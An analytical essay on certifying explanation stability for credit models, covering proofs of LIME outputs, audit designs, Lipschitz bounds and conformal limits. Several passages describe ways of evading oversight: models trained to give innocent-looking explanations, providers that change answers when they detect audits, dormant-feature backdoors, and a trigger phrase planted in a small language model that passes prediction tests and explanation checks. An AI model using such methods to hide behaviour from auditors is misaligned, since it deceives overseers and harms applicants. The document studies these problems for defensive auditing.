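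They tested the system on Adult, German Credit and another credit dataset, using networks with two layers of 16 units and forests of five or six trees. For the networks, with 300 noisy copies, the lender took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof of about 13 kilobytes, which the applicant could check in about 0.12 seconds. Rounding the weights to four decimal places, which the cryptography requires, lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

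For applicants far from the decision boundary, all the copies may get the same prediction, which leaves LIME nothing to explain. A variant called BorderLIME first finds a nearby point with the opposite prediction and explains that point instead. Using BorderLIME raised the time per proof from 1.2 to 4.9 minutes.

The versions that need the least computation skip the distance weights, and Yadav and colleagues consider the one with Gaussian noise the most practical. It is close to C-LIME with a penalty that shortens the list of features. Its attributions can be imprecise even when they are calculated correctly. With the noise standard deviation of 0.2 that they used, and ignoring the penalty, two runs with 300 copies for an applicant at a flat decision boundary with 20 features typically differ by more than a quarter of the attribution's length, though both would come with valid proofs.

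A similar system for SHAP would need more computation. With ten features and 100 comparison records, exact SHAP runs the model 102,400 times, about 340 times as many as LIME with 300 copies. If the time grew in proportion, each letter would take over eight hours. With one comparison record instead of 100, it would take about five minutes.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't detect a model trained to produce innocent-looking explanations for biased decisions. The lender would commit to that model and prove everything correctly. Preventing this would require a proof about how the lender trained the model, which Yadav and colleagues leave to other work. They also say that other methods have to ensure the explanations are stable and faithful. Their system therefore complements a robustness certificate, which a lender could prove for the same committed weights.

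Simpler technical measures prove less. In *Who Audits the Auditor?*, a 2026 paper on fraud detection, the server signs each answer together with a fingerprint of the registered model. The paper acknowledges that a compromised server could still run a different model. For the strongest protection available, it recommends secure hardware that attests which code ran, but this requires trust in the hardware's manufacturer.

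### Giving the auditor the model

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model to solve the problem, but they don't specify what kind. The smallest increase in access is permission to send chosen inputs to the model. An auditor could then compute SHAP scores independently, with 1,024 queries for ten features and a single baseline.

This works only if the lender gives the auditor the same answers as everyone else. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, recount a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, and then removed the advertisements those searches would have shown. A lender that recognises an audit needs to change very few answers to hide a disparity. In an audit of 400 people in two equal groups, changing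 two answers hides a one-percentage-point difference in approval rates.

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit in a larger set. For example, the lender has to produce decisions for 2,000 people, and the auditor reads 400 of those decisions with a cryptographic method that doesn't reveal which ones. A lender that wants to be 95% sure of passing then has to change more answers. The paper proves that 220 changes are enough in this example but treats 220 as the minimum. By a normal approximation, about 84 are enough. The reported detection rates, often about double those of an ordinary audit, are therefore probably too optimistic. The experiments concern differences in approval rates, but the same method could hide which explanations the auditor will check.

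Identifying a model from its outputs is unreliable. For coding services built on language models, *CertClaim* (2026) reports that existing tests either wrongly flag honest providers that changed a permitted setting or miss models derived from the one claimed. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) reports that many other verification methods need access that outside auditors don't have, such as access to the model's internal activations.

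A regulator with legal powers can ask a lender for the model itself, then check whether it got the right file by comparing the file's output with letters that applicants have already received. The lender can't tailor those letters to the audit, because it sent them before the regulator chose which ones to check. If the file reproduces the decision, the score and the reasons for all of 299 randomly chosen applicants, the regulator can be 95% confident that it would do so for at least 99% of all cases. The lender also has to hand over its comparison records and random seeds, because without them the file may fail to reproduce genuine letters.

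An auditor who can query the model the lender actually uses hardly needs the lender's explanations. The auditor can test for discrimination by changing a protected feature, or a suspected proxy such as the postcode, and recording how the score changes. This also works on models trained to give innocent-looking explanations, provided the auditor tests realistic combinations of features.

### Two models that pass the same tests

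*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (August 2026) provides the strongest argument for certifying explanations. It proves that two models can work differently and still get identical results on every test of their predictions, including accuracy, calibration and any other quantity that an auditor can compute from sampled inputs, their true outcomes and the models' answers.

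The construction needs only one extra feature. Suppose the application form has a field for a branch code, and the field is zero for everyone in the test data. An honest model gives the field no weight. A compromised model is identical except that it adds $W$ times the field to its score:

$$s'(x)=s(x)+W\,v,\qquad v=0\ \text{for everyone tested}.$$

The two models give the same answers on all the test data, so no statistic of those answers can distinguish them. Their gradients differ by $W$ in the branch-code feature, and their decisions differ once the lender starts filling in that field. In a simulation with 12 features and $W=8$, the two models made identical predictions on the test data. Once the dormant feature became active, the compromised model's accuracy was 0.41 and the honest model's was 0.82.

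A second theorem shows that the feature doesn't have to be exactly zero for everyone. If it is nearly always zero, the measured difference in accuracy grows in proportion to the feature's spread, while the difference in gradients remains large.

The theorem is correct, but the paper presents the construction only as an "existence witness" and doesn't claim that real models usually contain such a feature. Anyone who can choose the inputs can find the feature without the gradient, by setting the branch code to 1 and seeing the score change. An auditor therefore can't rely on a sample of ordinary cases, but the theorem doesn't rule out testing a model without seeing its weights.

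Many explanations would also miss the branch code. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero multiplies the feature's slope by its distance from the baseline, which is zero, so both models get the same attributions. SHAP replaces the applicant's zero with zeros from other people and gives the feature a score of zero, so a lender's SHAP letters would be the same under either model. The plain gradient reveals the difference, and so do SmoothGrad and C-LIME if they add noise to every feature.

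A robustness certificate wouldn't distinguish the models either. In the numerical check, both scores are linear, so both gradients are constant and therefore stable. The certificate in the theorem instead measures how far a model's gradients are from those of a trusted reference model, which an auditor investigating a dishonest lender usually doesn't have.

The experiments give only mixed support. In one, an attacker planted a rare word in the training messages of a text classifier, which learned to treat the word as a sign that a message would spread widely. As the share of altered messages rose, the attack's success rate increased from 28% to 88%, while the model's measured accuracy improved from 0.73 to 0.89. The drift in the model's attribution profile rose from 0.10 to 0.18, which is a warning sign, but it stayed below the paper's limit of 0.20 for a stable explanation, so the compromised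 model would have kept its certificate.

The other experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and the attacker planted a trigger phrase. When a fifth of one class's training texts contained the phrase, the attack succeeded 99% of the time. The prediction tests on clean texts showed nothing unusual, and neither did Integrated Gradients, because the phrase didn't appear in any of the texts it explained. The paper reports this as a limit of its approach.

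Checking explanations while a model is in use can work better because the trigger is then present. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) tested classifiers that give written reasons and found that poisoned ones often changed their prediction without giving reasons grounded in the text. The signal weakened when attackers also disguised the reasons, and the paper concludes that explanations are "useful traces, not certificates".

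The theorem's argument also applies to gradients. Suppose a lender's model has two unused fields, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and adds

$$W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_1+v_2-1.5)$$

to its score. When both fields are zero, this term is zero and so is its gradient. The model therefore matches an honest one in every prediction and every gradient on the test data. Setting either field to 1 on its own changes nothing. Only setting both to 1 activates the term, and an auditor who didn't know which fields to combine might have to try a great many combinations.

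An auditor could detect this in a small network by computing interval bounds on the gradient. If each field can take any value from 0 to 1, the input to the ReLU ranges from $-1.5$ to $0.5$ and can have either sign. The bound on the gradient is then as large as $W$, so the auditor can see that the fields may matter. But the auditor needs the weights to compute this bound.

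## What smoothness costs, compared across the certificates

Interval bounds can expose a pair of dormant fields, but only in a small network and only if the auditor has the weights. The other certificates' limits depend mostly on where the smoothness comes from. Proving that an explanation changes slowly requires something else that changes slowly, such as the model itself or an average over altered copies of the input.

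| Certificate | What must be smooth | Source of the smoothness | What the proof limits | Object it describes | Largest model in published tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, Lin and colleagues | Predictions | Model | Change in the scores | Exact SHAP values | Logistic regression, 4 features |
| Integrated Gradients | Predictions and gradient | Model | Change in the scores | Ordinary attribution | No figure for a deep network |
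| Gradient intervals, Wicker and colleagues | Gradient near one input | Training penalty | Range of each gradient entry | Plain gradient | Small convolutional networks |
| SmoothGrad and C-LIME | Predictions | Model and added noise | Change in the scores | Average over noisy copies | Two-layer networks, 15 features |
| Sparsified SmoothGrad | Nothing in the model | Added noise | Overlap of two lists | Average over noisy copies | ResNet-50 |
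| Pixel labels | Nothing in the model | Added noise | Label of each pixel | Vote over noisy copies | VGG-11, ViT-B/16 |
| Multiplicative Smoothing | Nothing in the model | Random masks | Prediction when features return | Averaged model | Vision transformer, RoBERTa |
| Stability rate | Nothing | None needed | Share of additions that keep the prediction | Original model | Vision transformer, RoBERTa |

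Published tests of certificates that require a smooth model cover only small models. Certificates that rely on noise or masks have been tested on standard image classifiers such as VGG-11, which has about 133 million parameters. But those certificates apply to an average or a vote instead of the ordinary explanation.

### Assuming a Lipschitz constant

SHAP's certificate needs only one number from the model, its Lipschitz constant $L$. For a logistic regression this takes one line of arithmetic. For a neural network, the difficulty is finding the steepest place. Take a network that adds up $n$ ReLU units, $f(x)=\sum_i\max(0,w_i^\top x)$. Wherever the same units are on, the slope is the sum of their weight vectors, so

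$$L=\max_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,n\}}\Big\|\sum_{i\in S}w_i\Big\|_2 .$$

With 2 features and 100 units, the input space has at most 200 regions with different slopes, and a computer can check them all. With 20 features, it can have about $3\times10^{20}$. *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, checking the regions one by one is essentially the best general method. The result holds even for this simple type of network, in which every unit adds to the output and none subtracts.

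With one more layer, even a rough estimate of the constant is out of reach in general. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) derives this from the problem of deciding whether a two-layer network ever gives a positive output, which is NP-hard (no known method solves every case quickly). If the output is never positive, adding a ReLU on top gives a network that is zero everywhere, so its constant is 0. Otherwise the new network's constant is above 0. Even an estimate guaranteed only to be within a factor of a million would distinguish the two cases, so computing one quickly would solve the NP-hard problem quickly. It is still possible to compute an upper bound on $L$, but no known fast method guarantees a close one for every network.

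The simplest upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' norms. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, cite measurements from 2018 and 2019 in which this product was too large by factors of about 100 to more than $10^{20}$. They also give an example with two consecutive units, $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x)$ and $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y)$. Since $y$ is never negative, $z$ is always zero, so the true constant is 0 even though the product is a million.

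On a three-layer MNIST network with 100 units per layer, the product was 26.78. A method that accounts for how neighbouring layers interact gave a proven bound of 17.88 in almost five minutes. Much of the gap came from arbitrary scaling. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged but can change the product. Kuang and colleagues searched for the best scaling and reduced the product to 21.94 in 31 seconds.

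Even a Lipschitz constant of 17.88 gives a very weak certificate. A class probability changes at most 0.35 times as fast as the network's raw outputs, so its constant is at most 6.3, and the published SHAP bound becomes vacuous once the input changes by about 0.16. By comparison, turning a single black pixel white changes the input by 1 if pixels run from 0 to 1.

An auditor should also ask how the lender computed the norms. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, warn that the power method, a common choice, approaches a layer's norm from below. If it stops 5% short in each of ten layers, the product is 40% too small and every certified radius is 1.67 times too large. They also describe exploitable flaws that other researchers found in a published certifier for predictions. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although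 attacks within that radius succeeded on an even larger share.

For gradient-based explainers, a Lipschitz constant $L$ for the model isn't enough to give a useful bound. Simpson and colleagues assume little more than this in their astuteness bounds for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and both bounds are vacuous. Their constant for SmoothGrad is $2L$ divided by the smallest distance between any two data points, so multiplying it by the distance between two applicants always gives at least $2L$. Gradients of length at most $L$ already can't differ by more than $2L$. The bound for Integrated Gradients has the same defect.

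### Whether better proofs would help

Some of the looseness comes from weak proofs, as with SHAP's factor of $\sqrt d$. The rest comes from the assumptions. If a model has Lipschitz constant $L$ and an explainer turns the model's output into an explanation with constant $L_E$, then the explanation's constant is at most $L_E L$. In February 2026, Sengupta and colleagues showed that this general bound can't be improved without assuming more. A linear model that multiplies its input by $L$, followed by an explainer that multiplies the result by $L_E$, reaches the bound.

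The theorem covers only explainers that use just the model's output at one point. Such an explainer would have to give Ana and Ben the same reasons, since both score 0.50. LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all use more than that one output. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the published SHAP bound is tight, and the bound is in fact not tight for two or more features.

Even a bound that some model reaches exactly, such as the corrected SmoothGrad bound, can be far too loose for the model a lender uses. In the worked audit, the linear scorecard's exact radius was more than four times the best general radius. Closing this gap takes more information about the model, since no proof from the same single number can do it.

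### Training a smooth model

A lender can avoid estimating $L$ by building a network whose constant is at most 1. The usual design uses layers that preserve distances, as a rotation does, and activation functions that never increase them. The product of the norms is then 1.

Accuracy has improved quickly but is still well below that of ordinary networks on large datasets. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained such networks with up to 2 billion parameters. Their best result on CIFAR-10 was 85.0%, or 92.7% with extra computer-generated training images, while ordinary networks exceed 95%. On ImageNet they reached 57.0%, compared with 49.3% for BRONet, a smaller network from 2025, or 52.3% when BRONet was trained with generated images. An ordinary ResNet-50, with about 26 million parameters, gets about 76%.

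The 57.0% network classified 41.2% of the test pictures correctly with a proof that no change of size 0.14 could alter the prediction. For a radius of 1, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network, which had 41.0% accuracy and certified 22.4% of pictures. That is a lot of accuracy to lose for radii too small to cover even brightening the whole picture by one grey level.

These certificates cover predictions. A Lipschitz constant of 1 also gives a weaker bound for SHAP. An image barely certified at radius 0.14 has a margin of 0.20 between its two highest class scores, and the sharper SHAP bound allows the attributions for that margin to move by up to 0.40, twice the margin. The constant gives no bound for plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, because LipNeXt's activation function replaces some values with their absolute values, which creates kinks like those of ReLU.

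Transformers are harder to constrain. Brau and colleagues explain that an attention layer, which lets each part of the input draw on the others, multiplies the input by itself. Like $x^2$, it gets steeper as the input grows, so it has no global Lipschitz constant. On inputs of limited size, the constant is finite but can be huge. They know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

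Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, modified attention to give it a Lipschitz constant and trained language models with 145 million parameters. With a bound below 10, the model predicted 21.2% of the tokens in internet text correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required a bound of $10^{264}$. The values inside this network never exceeded 160 on a large test batch, while those in the ordinary model reached 148,480. The true constant is therefore probably far smaller than $10^{264}$, but a certificate has to use the proved bound.

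Networks can also be made smoother with almost no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Newhouse and colleagues trained two simple networks to the same accuracy of about 45%, with Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. They used different optimisers and different ways of limiting the weights. Kuang and colleagues likewise found that the layer-by-layer product, though a loose bound for ordinary networks, works well as a constraint during training, because training can then make it much tighter.

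The effect of a smoothness constraint on accuracy also depends strongly on the dataset, according to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026). *LipSSD* (2026) applies such a constraint to a network that locates objects in pictures. The constrained network stayed competitive with the ordinary version on two datasets but performed worse on a third, Pascal VOC, and took about twice as long to train. None of these experiments used credit records. The constraint may reduce accuracy only slightly in a model with a few dozen features whose output already changes gradually. But a lender that wants a sharp cut-off, such as a minimum of 24 months of credit history, would have to replace it with a gradual change.

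A smooth gradient has a benefit beyond stability, because it makes the explanation informative about other inputs. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that gradient explanations become informative about a model once the reader also knows that they change slowly nearby. If the gradient's own constant is $\beta$, then

$$\big|f(x')-f(x)-\nabla f(x)^\top(x'-x)\big|\le\frac{\beta}{2}\|x'-x\|_2^2 .$$

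Lin and colleagues tested SHAP on a four-feature logistic regression for which $\beta$ is 3.37. An applicant who knows her gradient can therefore predict the effect of any change of size 0.1 to within 0.017. Without a limit on $\beta$, the gradient might be very different for inputs close to hers, and her prediction could be much less accurate.

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, argue that a robust model's explanations are robust without any change to the explainer, while making an unrobust model's explanations more robust can make them less faithful. Making the model robust, however, already lowers its accuracy or lengthens its training. The claim also depends on what "robust" means. In the credit model, the SHAP scores are stable but the plain gradient isn't. Tan and Tian prove the loss of faithfulness for SmoothGrad, and a single sine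 wave shows how large it can be.

### Smoothing the explainer

Suppose a model's output depends on one feature through $f(x)=A\sin(kx)$. The slope is $Ak\cos(kx)$, and SmoothGrad averages it over normal noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. Expanding the cosine gives one term with $\cos(k\varepsilon)$, which averages to $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$, and one with $\sin(k\varepsilon)$, which averages to zero. So

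$$\mathbb E\big[Ak\cos(k(x+\varepsilon))\big]=Ak\cos(kx)\,e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

For $k=5$ and $\sigma=1$, the last factor is about 4 in a million. With $A=1$, the model's output can swing from $-1$ to $1$ when the feature changes by 0.63, but the SmoothGrad score never exceeds 0.00002 in size. The explanation is almost perfectly stable, but it no longer shows the model's dependence on the feature.

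| Noise $\sigma$ | Share of the slope that remains | Lipschitz constant of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 25 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 22 |
| 0.2 | 61% | 15 |
| 0.5 | 4.4% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.0004% | 0.00009 |

Both columns fall by the same factor, so the explanation is no more stable relative to its own size than before. C-LIME gives the same scores. A real run with 100 copies would be worse still, because its sampling error at $\sigma=1$ would be about 0.35 and the printed score would be almost entirely noise.

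With a baseline of zero, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give the feature a score of $\sin(5x)$, which is its whole effect on the prediction. The score can change up to 5 times as fast as the input, just as the model's output can.

The loss matters most when an auditor is looking for a narrow rule. Suppose a model adds 0.3 to the estimated probability of default for applicants in a band of ages 0.1 standard deviations wide, or about 18 months if the standard deviation is 15 years. At $\sigma=1$, C-LIME's score for age is at most 0.0073 for any applicant. A feature that raises the probability by a steady 0.01 per standard deviation would rank above age, even though the age rule alone could decide whether the lender refuses an applicant in that band. A certificate for the C-LIME explanation would be valid but would give the auditor no information about the rule.

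Averaging is an advantage when the fast variation is noise. A doctor has no use for an attribution map that changes between two nearly identical photographs. A random forest's slope is zero almost everywhere, so an average over a neighbourhood is more useful. If a model combines a gradual trend with a rapid wave, as in $0.5x+\sin(5x)$, SmoothGrad at $\sigma=1$ returns almost exactly 0.5. That summary is right only if the wave is an accident of the training data rather than a rule.

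A reasonable choice is noise about as wide as the error in the data. If the standard deviation of income is \$40,000 and reported incomes are typically off by \$2,000, then $\sigma=0.05$. The sine wave would keep 97% of its slope, and most of the variation lost would be too fine for the lender to apply reliably. But the SmoothGrad bound at this noise level is $16M$, compared with $0.80M$ at $\sigma=1$, so the certificate covers only much smaller input changes.

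The lender could also make its decisions with the averaged model. The C-LIME explanation is exactly that model's gradient, so it would be faithful again, but the deployed model would no longer respond to the sine wave either. If the wave reflected a real pattern, the lender would lose accuracy in exchange for stability, as it would with a 1-Lipschitz network. It would also have to run the original model many times for each decision. Brau and colleagues point out that the voting bound behind the pixel certificates is a Lipschitz condition on this kind of averaged model, once its probabilities are rescaled.

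### Bounds near one applicant

Local bounds can leave out steep parts of the input space far from the applicant. Like the interval bounds on the gradient, they use the exact slopes of ReLU units that are certain to be on or off within a small region. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) passes this information from layer to layer, and its computing time grows linearly with the number of layers. As the region shrank, its certified bound approached the size of the gradient at the region's centre. No valid local bound can be smaller than that, so the bound is almost tight for very small regions.

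An auditor should check that a reported local Lipschitz constant is a bound. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, the CLEVER method estimates the local constant from a sample of gradients and gives no certificate. Methods that compute the exact local constant do give a certificate, but they work only for small networks.

Local bounds fit some explainers better than others. Like SHAP's masked inputs, SmoothGrad's noisy copies are hard to cover. With 20 features and $\sigma=1$, a typical copy is 4.5 away from the applicant, so a bound that covers it must hold over a large region. Plain gradients need a bound on how fast the gradient changes, but the methods for computing local bounds limit the gradient itself.

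### Conformal certificates

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, the August 2026 paper with the dormant branch code, also proposes a stability certificate that needs no constant for the network. The paper uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past results into a limit for the next case. Applied to a lender, it could work as follows:

1. Choose some applicants at random and generate many slightly altered copies of each one's data.
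2. For each copy, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the data. Record a high value for each applicant, such as the largest ratio.
3. Sort the recorded values and use one near the top as the limit. With 99 applicants and a target of 95%, this is the 95th smallest.

If the next applicant comes from the same population, her recorded value has at least a 95% probability of being at or below the limit. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model being smooth, so the method works for default LIME and for boosted trees, which have no finite Lipschitz constant. Astuteness also describes a population, but it measures the share of pairs that meet a fixed limit, while the conformal method finds the limit for a chosen share.

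This guarantee is much weaker than a Lipschitz bound. One applicant in 20 may exceed the limit, and the auditor doesn't know which. For the rest, the limit covers only randomly generated copies, not every possible change. For the applicant with 18 irrelevant features, described at the start, only about one change in 90 million flipped the gradient, so her recorded ratio would almost certainly be zero. If most of the other applicants were like her, the certified limit would also be zero, even though a small change to income and savings would reverse the reasons for each of them.

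The guarantee also assumes that new applicants resemble the old ones, so it can stop holding over time. A recession or a new advertising campaign, for example, could change who applies. The paper allows for limited shifts by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones, but it offers no guarantee for unlimited shifts. In its test on a deep network, the paper smooths the explanations before applying the conformal step, so that certificate also describes an average.

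In return, the method is practical. At 10 seconds per SHAP explanation, as in the worked audit, explaining 99 applicants and 100 altered copies of each takes about 28 hours. The lender does this once for each model, and the limit then applies to new applicants without further computation as long as the population stays the same.
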